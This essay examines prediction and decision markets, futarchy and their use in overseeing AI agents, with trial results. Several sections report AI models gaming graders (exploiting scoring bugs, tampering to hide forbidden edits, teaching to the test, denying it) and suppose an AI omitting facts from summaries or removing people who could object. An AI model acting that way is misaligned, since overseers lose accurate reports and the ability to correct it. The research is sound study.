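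An agent rewarded for passing has a reason to rig the program, but so does an agent rewarded only for accurate forecasts. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 90% forecast of a genuine repair scores 0.09 on average, while a 100% forecast of a rigged program scores 0. The developer could remove this second incentive by having a different system make the forecast. That system would still be right to predict that the rigged program will pass, so the developer would also have to ask whether the agent is likely to cheat.

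### AI systems that gamed their graders

AI researchers call this kind of metric gaming "reward hacking". NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers who train a model by rewarding results have to design the tasks carefully, or the model may settle on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which tests AI systems, reports that leading models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. It found that the models did this even though they could recognise that users didn't want it, and that they disavowed cheating when asked.

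How often models game a measure depends heavily on the test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on two existing sets of programming problems. In one set, ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring the instructions. The instructions express the goal, and the tests are a faulty measure of it. The models gamed 78% to 100% of these problems. On the other set, EvilGenie, they cheated at most 2% of the time. The ImpossibleBench result suggests that a manager who sets an unreachable target should expect a faked result. It doesn't mean that the models cheat on most ordinary work, because no honest solution could have passed.

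Models also cheat when an honest solution would work. When Vaid told agents in his experiments that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found agents doing something very close to teaching to the test. They wrote training data for a model, looked at which test questions it got wrong, wrote new examples to cover those questions and tested it again. This accounted for 22 of the 24 cases of gaming by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models. OpenAI's GPT models gamed the tests much less often, usually by repeating the same training recipe with different random starting points and keeping the result with the highest score. As with the 1,000 policies, part of the winner's advantage was luck. Here too, the opportunity to game the test mattered as much as the model, because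 no agent gamed the test built on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

Training on measured results may itself encourage gaming. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluating AI, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while a related model with additional training by trial and reward did so in 13.9%. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence about training in general.

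The best evidence for Hanson's independent agencies comes from *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks in which agents could not see how they would be graded. AI reviewers read all 2,912 attempts by fourteen models, and people checked each case of suspected cheating. They found 38 attempts (1.3%) to exploit the grading. One model altered the program that collected its changes to hide edits it wasn't allowed to make. Tampering never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. Another model wrote shortcuts for the functions it could see, and these failed hidden checks.

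Gaming at a rate of 1.3% would still matter if it worked. Among 100 plans, there is a 73% chance that at least one is gamed, and a successful exploit could easily give that plan the highest score. An overseer who picks the highest-scoring plan would then choose a gamed one far more often than 1.3% of the time.

Newer models may game their graders less. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (December 2026), Cawley reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The security company Gray Swan has published a tracker that shows which models are especially prone to gaming their graders, according to the German news article *Reward-Hacking* (2026).

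Counts like these mostly cover cheating that a reviewer can recognise. *EvalSafetyGap* also treats it as reward hacking when a model puts too little work into qualities that nobody measures. For example, an agent might repair a program properly and pass every hidden check, but leave code that no engineer can maintain. Using a clean copy of the grading code would not change the result, because the agent would not have tampered with the grader.

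## Which judgments stay with people

An engineer who has to work on that agent's code will soon find out how bad it is. If the company has her grade the code after six months and counts the grade in its measure, forecasters will have a reason to predict her grade. The company still relies on people to decide that readable code matters and, later, to judge whether the agent wrote it. Someone also has to change the measure when it proves faulty, and may want the power to refuse a plan that the forecasts favour.

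### Saying what happened

Someone has to decide what happened before a forecaster can be paid, and that can take judgement even when the question looks simple. In April 2026 Kalshi ran a market on which AI model would be "top-ranked" at the end of the month, but its rule didn't name a ranking. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI traders, excluded this market because rankings can disagree on a given day. The outcome depended on which ranking the operator chose, so traders were forecasting that choice.

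Exchanges settle bets in different ways. A team at Kalshi checks outcomes against sources named in advance, and a committee handles unclear cases. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone puts down a deposit and states the result. The statement stands unless somebody disputes it within a set period, which can be as short as two hours. People dispute about 1.5% of statements, and holders of UMA's token vote on the answer in those cases.

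*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether AI systems could judge how prediction market questions turned out. Three models, now well behind the best, answered 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. A vote weighted by the models' confidence agreed with Kalshi 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. When the models debated first, agreement fell to about 76%, because confident but wrong answers from some models led others to abandon correct ones.

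On 47% of the questions, all three models agreed with high confidence, and they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota proposes settling such questions automatically and sending the others to people. The figures imply that the vote got only about 71% of the others right, so a lack of confident agreement was a useful sign that a question needed a person. Agreement is less reassuring when all the models read the same search results, as they did here, because one planted report could mislead them all.

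A person who can't check every result can check a random sample. Lehmann (2024) explains in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only a chance that someone will check the forecast. A hospital manager with 200 forecasts about ward stocks could count the stock for ten of them, chosen at random, as long as the forecasters don't know which ten. If she multiplied the payments by 20, each forecaster would expect to gain as much from accuracy as if she had checked all 200.

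### Results that arrive late or never

Sampling doesn't help with results that are decades away. Suppose a trader thinks a welfare contract is worth 10% more than its price. If she has to hold it for twenty years, she expects to gain only about 0.5% a year beyond the return on the asset she staked, which is hardly worth the research.

One of Hanson's answers is to define welfare partly by next year's official value. With a discount of 3% a year, the formula could be

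total welfare = 0.03 × this year's welfare + 0.97 × next year's official total.

Next year's total is defined the same way, so unless someone changes the definition, the formula is equivalent to a discounted average over all future years. Hanson doesn't explain how an exchange would pay such a contract. It could pay the first part at the end of the year and cover the rest with 0.97 of a new contract, which the holder could keep or sell.

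The formula also means that agencies don't have to measure every future year by every definition the country has ever used. But it makes today's bets depend heavily on later people's values. At a 3% discount rate, 54% of the weight falls on years after the first twenty, and legislators may redefine welfare many times by then. Traders have to forecast those changes, including any they think are mistakes.

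Some outcomes would leave nobody to pay the bets. Lehmann gives the example of a firm that asks a forecaster how likely it is to go bankrupt this quarter and pays him at the end of the quarter. The forecaster does best to say zero whatever he believes, because he won't get paid if the firm fails. Hanson accepts that betting markets have the same flaw, since their prices reflect only the futures in which the market survives.

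Suppose a research programme would raise welfare from 0.60 to 0.62 if the country survives, but has a 5% chance of destroying the country. Traders can't collect their winnings if the country is destroyed. If they ignore that outcome, they will price welfare at 0.62 with the programme and 0.60 without it, and the programme will pass. Hanson would have the agencies estimate afterwards how much danger the country had survived and include that danger in measured welfare. If destruction counts as zero and the agencies put the danger at 5%, measured welfare under the programme is 0.95 × 0.62, or about 0.59. Traders who expect this will price the programme below 0.60, and it will fail.

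The correction is only as accurate as the agencies' estimate. If traders expected the agencies to put the danger at 2%, the price would be about 0.61 and the programme could pass. The country's survival wouldn't show which estimate was right, because survival was likely under either one.

One AI safety researcher has proposed handling such cases with a slower adjudicator that people trust, which would estimate the death toll from a plague or a nuclear war before one happens. Bets about physics already work roughly like this. Traders can't bet directly on a particle, so they bet on whether a respected journal will publish a certain result. In both cases, traders predict what a trusted source will eventually conclude. A country could start with a simple adjudicator and improve it over time. Private bettors could choose whichever adjudicator they liked, but somebody would have to choose the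 one that settles the bets used for government decisions.

Other questions have no natural point at which to settle a bet. *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science* (Klett, 2026) gives the example of what AI models are really seeking when they do well in training. Hanson has suggested settling scientific bets by the eventual consensus, but Klett objects that scientists' opinions may be biased and that getting them to agree is hard, especially in a young field.

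Klett proposes a market that never settles. Scientists would run separate markets on the results of their experiments and commit in advance to put their profits into bets for or against the broader idea, depending on what they found. Traders would bet on the idea if they expected future experiments to support it. People would still have to judge which experiments bear on which idea. A scientist could announce that an easy arithmetic test will count as evidence that a model reasons well, and the market would work only if traders recognized that the test is weak evidence.

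### Paying forecasters by a later forecast

An overseer who can't observe the truth can still compare forecasters with one another. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that does this. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast there is a small, fixed chance that the market ends. The last forecast then stands in for the truth, and an earlier forecaster earns

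*r* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) log[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the forecast she found, *q* is the one she gave and *r* is the last one. The final few forecasters get a flat fee.

Suppose the market forecast is a 50% chance that a new supplier will cause shortages, and a nurse who knows the supplier raises it to 70%. If a logarithmic rule, using natural logarithms, scores her change against the last forecast, she earns 0.17 when that forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 when it is 40%.

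The nurse would gain little by misleading the forecasters who come after her, because the last of them will also have seen information from several others, so her report has little effect on the last forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with enough later forecasters, honesty is her best strategy if everyone else is honest. Forecasters who come too near the end for this to hold receive the flat fee.

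Futarchy's conditional markets never test forecasts about rejected policies. A self-resolving market could fill this gap by paying for such forecasts without the government having to try the policies.

The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational and start from the same beliefs, and that each one's information is independent of the others' once the true answer is given. Copies of one AI model would break the last assumption, because later copies would repeat the first one's mistake instead of diluting it. Dishonest arrangements can also be stable. If the market opened at 50% and everyone says "yes" when they mean "no", they earn exactly what honest forecasters would. If everyone repeats the same number, however, they all earn zero, so they would do better to be honest.

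Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding answers that nobody can verify and doesn't yet recommend them, because the evidence is sparse and weak. Many are so complicated that people don't understand how to earn more by being honest. The simplest method pays people when their answers match, which discourages them from using special knowledge. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph has reason to write only "lynx", since the next person probably won't recognise the species.

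Lehmann's most encouraging example is an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people. Some learned that they would earn the most by predicting what a separate group of expert forecasters had said. This group was significantly more accurate than people who were not rewarded for accuracy. The result may depend on participants believing that the experts were more accurate than they were. An AI forecaster asked to predict a hospital manager's opinion would often have good reason to believe that the manager was less accurate than it was.

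*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a related method to language models. The method scores one model's answer by how much it helps a second model, called the expert, predict a third model's answer. If reading the first answer doubles the probability the expert gives to the third model's answer, the first answer's score is log 2. The idea is that true and informative answers help predict what other informed models will say.

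Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give false answers, then used these scores to retrain it. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. In separate tests, AI judges that only graded the answers did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while the new method still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. That is promising for people overseeing systems more capable than they are. But the method's guarantees cover a model that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs further research.

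### AI safety via market making

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a market in which a person gives the verdict. It uses two AI models, a market maker and a trader. The market maker predicts what the person will think about a question at the end of the process. The trader looks for an argument or evidence that will move the person's view as far as possible from that prediction. The market maker then predicts again, and the two continue until its predictions stop changing. After training, the overseer keeps the market maker and discards the trader.

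Suppose a manager is deciding whether to approve a software change, and the market maker predicts a 40% chance that she will say yes. If the trader finds a test result that would raise that chance to 60%, it can in effect buy a contract worth 60 cents for 40. The market maker can avoid such losses only by predicting what she would think after hearing every argument that could change her mind. A trained market maker should therefore give her that answer without making her listen to all the arguments.

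Hubinger says each model must optimize only for its current step. Otherwise the trader could release its evidence in small pieces and collect a reward for each. To discourage lying, he would let the trader question a saved earlier copy of itself and show the person any contradictions. He admits that people may still find some false arguments more convincing than true ones, and the questioning helps only if it exposes those arguments.

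Researchers who discussed the proposal also found that the predictions may never settle if the trader can always say something to change the person's mind, and that long problems are hard for someone who can check only short arguments. Hubinger suggested letting the trader cite the market maker's answers to smaller questions, but those answers could then support each other in a circle. For example, the trader could defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing the market maker's answer that 8 − 5 = 2, and defend that answer by citing 2 + 5 = 8. People would catch this circular argument but might miss one in a long calculation.

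Few people have followed up on the idea. The AI Alignment Forum's topic page, *Market making (AI safety technique)*, was still a stub with three posts in March 2025. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that existing models could play the two roles, but Holmes had not yet built the training steps.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version on questions with known answers. The same model played both market maker and trader, and no person took part. The market maker gave a judgement, read the trader's argument and revised its judgement, for up to ten rounds. Averaged over each test, models in the Qwen family gained 6 to 10 percentage points in accuracy. GPT-4.1 gained 2.5 points on a test of common misconceptions and lost 1.2 points on a test of common sense. OpenAI's two open-weight models got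 worse on four of the five tests.

These results show that some models can improve their answers by considering objections. They provide little evidence about Hubinger's main worry, because Gho and colleagues assumed good faith from both models and tested no deceptive traders.

Each of these methods rewards a forecaster for predicting the judge's verdict, which matches the truth only to the extent that the judge finds it. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of doing serious harm, and reviewers will notice the harm 40% of the time. If they never raise a false alarm, the best forecast is a 4% chance that they report harm. Distilled human judgement has the same limit. The overseer can narrow the gap between verdict and truth by giving reviewers more time or paying someone to look for harm, but a forecaster that can influence the reviewers gains by making their verdicts easier to predict.

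### The veto market, step by step

People may also discover that they asked for the wrong thing. Legislators can change the welfare measure, but a policy may do permanent damage before they get round to it. Hanson's veto market is meant to stop such policies in advance:

1. Someone proposes a policy and names a short period during which the markets can approve it.
2. Traders price welfare, as the country defines it today, with and without the policy.
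3. They also price welfare as the country will define it after a delay, such as a year, with and without the policy.
4. The policy becomes law if prices clearly favour it under today's definition and don't clearly count against it under the later one.
5. After the delay, everyone can see whether the definition has changed. The agencies eventually publish welfare under both definitions, and the exchange settles the bets that still stand.

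Take the software change that would save 500 hours and raise the chance of an outage from 1% to 4%. The company counts an outage as 10,000 lost hours, which puts the change 200 hours ahead of leaving the software alone. An engineer notices that an outage would cut off a helpline, and she expects the company to raise the figure to 20,000 within a year. That would put the change 100 hours behind. If traders think there is a chance *p* of the revision, the later definition favours the change by

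200 − 300*p* hours.

The veto market can block the change only if *p* is above two-thirds. When *p* is 90%, the change is 70 hours behind. The engineer can profit from noticing the helpline if she bets before other traders know about it. Nobody has to persuade management to revise the measure before the decision.

Hanson concedes that this may give more power to representatives who have private information about how the definition will change, but he thinks that may be an acceptable drawback if it prevents bad decisions. A larger weakness is that the veto relies completely on the later definition. If legislators adopt a worse measure next year, the market will block good policies this year because they score badly on that measure.

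The forecasters may also influence that definition. An AI system that has bet against a revision and also writes management's summaries could leave the helpline out of them. If nobody then revises the measure, the system wins its bets and its forecast looks accurate. Similarly, if managers accept an agent's proposal to replace the engineers who understand the servers, there may be nobody left in a year who would object. Hanson's ban on policies that change the measure would help only if a court or a manager recognised this plan as such a policy.

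Causing a false veto can also be cheap, because the refund exploit works here too. A company could limit the damage by treating a veto as a reason for people to examine the plan, though this would cause a delay.

### Binding, advisory and veto-only forecasts

An overseer also has to decide how much power to give the forecasts. They can be binding, as in futarchy, or advisory, with people deciding after they read them. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, for example, Tesla's chair consults conditional markets before deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. In a veto-only arrangement, forecasts can stop a plan but can't force anyone to carry it out.

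Binding forecasts give less distorted prices because traders know how the decision will be made. If a person can overrule the forecasts, traders have to guess when she will do so and what she will know then. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* warns about this situation, which can cause decision selection bias.

Suppose an outage means 10,000 lost hours, and the servers are fragile half the time. The software change raises the chance of an outage from 1% to 7% when the servers are fragile and leaves it at 1% when they are sound, so the average with the change is still 4%. The manager can find out which state the servers are in, but the forecasters can't.

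If forecasts are binding, the change goes ahead, because it is still worth 100 hours on average, compared with −100 for leaving the software alone. If forecasts are advisory and the manager approves the change only when the servers are sound, the result is 400 hours when they are sound and −100 when they are not. The average is then 150 hours, so her judgement adds 50.

It also changes the forecast. If traders know that she approves the change only when the servers are sound, they will price it, conditional on approval, at 400 hours. That price is accurate as long as she keeps checking. But if she stops checking because the price is high, the average result falls back to 100 hours.

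A veto-only arrangement can have the same problem. Suppose the forecasts block any change with more than a 2% chance of an outage. If the company asks for the chance of an outage given that the manager approves the change, the answer is 1% and the change passes. She may conclude from this that the forecaster has checked the servers, although the forecaster was counting on her to check them. If the company instead asks for the chance of an outage if it made the change regardless of her opinion, the answer is 4% and the forecasts block the change every time.

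The table compares the average results, in hours. The last column shows the results if the true loss from an outage is 20,000 hours but the company still measures it as 10,000.

| Arrangement | Outage costs 10,000 | Outage really costs 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | 100 | −300 |
| Advisory, and the manager checks the servers | 150 | 50 |
| Advisory, and she trusts the price instead | 100 | −300 |
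| Veto-only, with forecasts that ignore her opinion | −100 | −200 |
| Binding, and forecasters know the servers' state | 150 | 50 |

The veto-only rule loses the most when the measure is right, but it does less damage than an uninformed binding rule when the measure badly understates the harm. The bottom row matches the manager's best result without giving her any power to overrule the forecasters. So in this example, she does as well by telling them what she knows as by keeping it to herself and overriding them. Sharing her knowledge this way is close to Hanson's remedy of having informed insiders trade.

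An override is more useful when she objects to something other than the forecast. Suppose the change would also record everything the staff type, and the measure doesn't count that. More information about the servers wouldn't help, because the forecasters could be right about every outage and still recommend the change. Refusing for that reason also barely affects the prices. Traders can see from the proposal that she may object, but they learn nothing from her refusal about how many hours the change would have saved.

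She could therefore publish the grounds on which she will refuse a plan, pass on any facts that affect the forecasts, and record each refusal. If she keeps refusing plans because they spy on staff, the company should add privacy to its measure. With 1,000 changes a day, she would have time to read only a few plans, so she might start with those that nobody could undo.

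## What trials of decision markets have shown

There are few examples of decision markets being used in practice. The first large attempt, by the US government, ended before anyone had placed a bet. Some organisations have used conditional markets to advise on real decisions, and a few have bound themselves to follow the prices.

### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for markets to forecast national security matters. One of the firms it chose, Net Exchange, brought in Hanson to help design the Policy Analysis Market. In Hanson's account, the team planned to cover eight nations in the Middle East. Every quarter, traders would forecast each nation's military activity, political instability and economic growth, along with US involvement there. The designers chose these measures,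 and a research company, the Economist Intelligence Unit, would judge the outcomes. The company charged so much that the team gave up its plan to cover the whole world.

The prices would have advised officials without binding them. Polk, Hanson and colleagues, in *The Policy Analysis Market*, describe a public market in which only a bank would know who the traders were. Traders could bet on combinations of events, such as what would happen to Saudi Arabia's stability if US troops left. Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, reproduces an example from the project's website, written around the war in Iraq. It gives a price for each combination of two events:

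| | Iraq's government survives a month of war | Iraq's government falls within the month |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 |

The chance that Jordan's monarchy falls is 0.30/0.50, or 60%, if Iraq's government lasts the month, and 0.05/0.50, or 10%, if it doesn't. An official would learn that traders connect a longer war with the monarchy's fall, but not whether one would cause the other.

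A market with so many combinations needs either a great many traders or a dealer who will always trade. In an early rehearsal, a dozen students with real money made only about a dozen trades over several days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then tested an automated dealer in the laboratory, where six people had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, enough to cover every combination of answers to eight yes-or-no questions. The dealer gave the most accurate results of the methods tested. *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) also compared such markets with people who worked alone and reported their estimates to a scoring rule. The dealer loses money on average, so Net Exchange set aside $50,000 for its losses and limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

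On 28 July 2003 two senators accused the project of letting people bet on terrorist attacks. Hanson says this was false, but the website's sample screen did include the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The secretary of defense cancelled the project the next morning. According to Hanson, nobody in Congress had asked whether the accusation was true. The Senate had already voted to cut the responsible office's funding because of a separate surveillance programme, so the project might not have survived anyway. It left no forecasts to check, and better forecasts would not have answered the senators, because they objected to the subject of the bets.

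### Optimism's contest for grants

The best-documented trial took place in 2025 at the Optimism Collective, which governs a group of blockchains called the Superchain. Optimism used a market to choose which of 22 projects would each receive a grant of 100,000 of its own OP tokens. It decided in advance to judge projects by growth in "total value locked", the dollar value of the cryptocurrency people have deposited with a project. Forecasters estimated how much each project's deposits on the Superchain would grow between 20 March and 12 June if it received a grant. The market's forecasts were binding, so the five projects with the highest forecasts received the grants. Optimism's grants council separately ranked the same 22 projects.

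Forecasters bet play money and could win real tokens. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 5,898 trades and counts 430 forecasters after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly 89% of these forecasters had never taken part in Optimism's governance. The table lists the five projects the market chose and the three that only the council placed in its top five.

| Project | Forecast growth | Market's rank | Council's rank |
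|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | below 10 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 |
| Reservoir | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 |

The market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's top five. The forecasts had implied a lead of about $16 million. But nearly all of the advantage came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. Of all the projects either side selected, the market picked the two that grew most and the one that did worst.

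The forecasts were much too high. The growth forecast for the five winners adds up to about $239 million, while a commenter on the report put their actual growth at about $31 million. Optimism suggests that play money encouraged inflated forecasts because forecasters had no real money to lose, that some forecasters were trying to win grants for particular projects, and that the market's starting figure of 50 million play tokens influenced their estimates. Every forecast in the table lies between $37 million and $59 million, which fits the last explanation.

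Play money alone is a weaker explanation, since Servan-Schreiber found that it forecast American football about as well as real money did. His players could not influence the games, though, while Optimism's forecasters could decide who got a grant. The prizes may also have done some harm. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* gives percentage profit a weight of 75% in ranking forecasters. A forecaster with play money and a chance at a prize has an incentive to take long shots, because losing everything is no worse than finishing second-last. Optimism also had to correct the rankings after someone entered some percentages at a hundredth of their correct value.

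The market ranked Rocket Pool first and the council ranked it second, but its measured deposits stayed at zero. Rocket Pool issues a token that people can deposit with other projects. It was working to increase those deposits, but the measure counted only deposits with Rocket Pool itself. Neither the traders nor the council had worked out what the measure would count. The measure, total value locked, also rose and fell with cryptocurrency prices. If a project holds 10,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and the price of ether rises from $2,000 to $2,500, its total value locked grows by $5 million without any new deposits.

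The rule had a deeper fault that even perfect forecasts would not have fixed. It ranked projects by their growth with a grant and ignored how much they would grow without one. Suppose one project will grow by $40 million with or without a grant, and another will grow by $10 million only if it gets one. The rule funds the first project, even though the grant adds nothing to its growth. Under futarchy as Hanson describes it, traders would price both cases for each project, and the decision rule would compare the differences.

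Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later estimated what the grants had achieved. Once the analysis allows for how each project was already growing, the apparent increase in deposits from the grants is no longer statistically significant. Its 8,514 observations are repeated readings from the same 22 projects, only five of which had a grant from the market. Polynomial, in fifth place, and Silo, in sixth, had forecasts less than 0.1% apart, so it was close to chance which of them got a grant. This was far from Hanson's rule, which acts only when one price is clearly higher.

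The comparison with the council is disputed as well. Someone who had voted on the council's side said the council had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, had left some votes blank and made "a poor control group". Optimism answered that the council had been free to run its usual process. The critic proposed comparing the market with a random selection, which would have shown whether the forecasts added anything. Optimism concluded that futarchy did at least as well as the council, but each side had only three projects and one project accounted for the difference, so the result doesn't rule out that futarchy did worse.

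### Real money, research projects and a funder's own choices

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large cryptocurrency exchange, followed in July 2025 with a real-money trial. Traders forecast which of four lending services would hold the most deposits on Unichain, the foundation's blockchain, a month later (Geer, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*, 2025). The service with the highest forecast would receive $100,000. Trading lasted four days, and Morpho won (Uniswap, *Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1*, 2025).

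Walsh (2025), in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*, reports that people traded $70,000 and that Morpho's average deposits rose by $207 million. The update doesn't give the market's forecast or the results for the other three services, so it is unclear whether the traders were accurate or whether Morpho was the right choice. The Uniswap Foundation had also committed a separate $250,000 to encourage lending through Morpho on Unichain, which makes it harder to credit the growth to the grant. The same update lists Morpho's deposits at $141 million in September, so either much of the money soon left or the two figures measure different things.

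In the Uniswap Foundation's trial, traders staked less than the grant was worth, even with a subsidy. According to *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs*, the foundation set aside $100,000 over two planned rounds to subsidise traders and the people who supplied the market with money. Hanson expects binding markets to attract traders without subsidies, but markets of this size apparently need them.

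*AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a 2025 trial in which Geodesic, a new company, planned to use play-money markets on Manifold to choose three AI safety research projects from nine proposals. Geodesic itself chose the measures, which included whether a paper would appear within nine months, whether a leading conference would accept it, and whether it would gather ten citations in a year. Other measures counted upvotes on the online forum LessWrong. The company would average the forecasts and choose the highest-scoring project in each of three groups.

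That average can mislead, because the forecasts about acceptance and citations apply only if the project produces a paper. A project with a 20% chance of producing a paper, and then a 90% chance of acceptance and a 90% chance of reaching ten citations, averages 67%. A project with a 90% chance of producing a paper and 40% chances on the other two measures averages 57%. The first project ranks higher, although it has an 18% chance of ending in an accepted paper and the second has a 36% chance. This can happen even when every forecast is accurate, so better forecasting wouldn't fix it.

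A reader cited Goodhart's law and worried that such contests would encourage people to exploit the forum's upvotes. Geodesic replied that nine ideas left little room for this and that it was using several measures to guard against it. It also declined to make any choices at random, arguing that the market would decide and that the mentors, who knew the projects best, would be trading. Those are two of the conditions under which Hanson expects little decision selection bias. Work was due to start in December 2025, so the deadline for citations could fall as late as September 2027.

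Traders had an easier task in a trial at Filecoin, a data storage network. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes markets on which projects would be in the best-funded tenth and which would be in the worst-funded tenth. The markets settled according to how the funders divided the money, so a trader who knew the funders' tastes could be right about every project without learning which ones did any good.

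### MetaDAO and government by token price

The longest-running use of binding markets is at MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain. *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024) distinguishes MetaDAO's method, which uses the price of a token as the welfare measure, from contests such as Optimism's, which use some other number. In *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news and data company, describes a rule with a 3% margin between the token's average prices with and without a proposal. Blockworks reports that every decision about MetaDAO's money and tokens goes through these markets.

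Trading was thin until late 2025. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* puts trading on proposals at $205,000 in the third quarter and $3.6 million in the fourth, as the number of organisations launched this way grew from two to eight. In October the market approved a private sale of up to two million MetaDAO tokens, which raised $10 million.

Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* reports that revenue then fell by close to 80%, to $556,000 in the first quarter of 2026, though others, such as Umia, were by then copying the model. These figures reflect the service's popularity but are poor evidence of whether its markets led to good decisions, because most of the revenue came from fees on token trading, which rise and fall with enthusiasm for cryptocurrency.

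The clearest test of a decision came on 31 July 2026, when someone submitted a malicious proposal to Umbra, a privacy project that had raised its capital through MetaDAO. Blockworks' *The Market Said No* calls it a $1.57 million stress test, which the markets passed. That is good evidence that traders will defend an organisation when the stakes are high and the harm is plain. Vague proposals and threats are harder cases, and *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* would still use human reviewers for them.

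A token price is also an unusually easy measure to use. It already exists, it changes by the minute, and bets on it can settle without anyone having to judge what happened. It is also close to what the holders want, so it leaves out little. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024), a scholarly case study, finds MetaDAO's markets well suited to maximising the token's value but treats it as debatable whether they suit other kinds of governance. A hospital has no comparable number, and having one would solve most of the manager's problem before any forecasting began.

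Even when token price is the measure, markets cannot judge decisions that are too small to affect it. Blockworks gives the example of an organisation changing its mascot, which no trader would expect to move the price. Much more valuable proposals can also fall below the threshold. Pine Analytics' figures imply that MetaDAO's own tokens were worth about $150 million at the end of 2025. If a proposal had to raise that value by 3% to pass, traders would have to expect it to add about $4.5 million, so a plan worth $1 million would fail.

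### AI traders

As of early December 2026, no trial of AI agents trading in a decision market appears to have published results, apart from simulations. A prototype entered in ETHGlobal's Open Agents hackathon has AI traders forecast an organisation's results with and without a proposal and then trade on both. Gnosis AI, which builds forecasting agents, presented its work in July 2025. The programme for the talk, EthCC's *AI agents on prediction markets* (2025), mentions futarchy as a possible use but reports no trial of it.

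A related experiment gives some reason for caution. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic laboratory markets, in which buyers and sellers call out offers until somebody accepts, with language models in place of people. Prices in such markets usually settle near the level where supply meets demand when people trade, but with language models they settled more slowly or not at all, and fewer of the worthwhile trades took place. The models also differed widely from one another. When they decided to accept an offer, their written reasoning shifted from strategy to urgency.

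These were markets in ordinary goods, where trading doesn't require forecasting skill. But a futarchy compares two prices at a deadline, and if one has stabilized while the other is still changing, the gap between them may reflect the traders more than the policy. An automated dealer like the one designed for the Policy Analysis Market might help, since agents would no longer have to work out what price others would accept, but Struski and colleagues' result doesn't show whether it would.

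### How much the trials can show

Optimism's market and its council disagreed about three projects, which is too few to show which of them chooses better. Even if the market had come out ahead on all three, random choices would do as well one time in eight. If a decision market picks the better of two options 60% of the time, a researcher would need about 194 decisions, with the results of both options known, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from random choice at the 5% significance level.

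Trials of decision markets almost never show how the rejected option would have turned out. The grant contests come closest, because anyone can see how an unfunded project does without a grant, though not what it would have done with one. There is less to compare for MetaDAO's decisions. Its token rose more than fivefold around the time of the October sale, on news of a new product, so the later price is almost no evidence of whether selling was wise. Funders could learn far more by drawing lots among the projects near the cutoff, where Optimism already had two that were practically tied.

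Hanson wanted to test decision markets first in laboratories, then in firms, then in government agencies. Laboratory experiments have tested parts of the idea, such as manipulation and bets on combinations of events. Firms and agencies have mostly tested forecasting. The Foresight Institute's *Robin D Hanson* credits him with helping to design the first markets inside a company, at the software firm Xanadu in 1990, and later two large forecasting markets, DAGGRE and SciCast, for the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Forecasting for an agency is easier to arrange than deciding for one. The designers of the Policy Analysis Market had considered running it inside the government, but the law made it hard for agencies to make conditional payments to one another, and no single agency was interested enough to run it.

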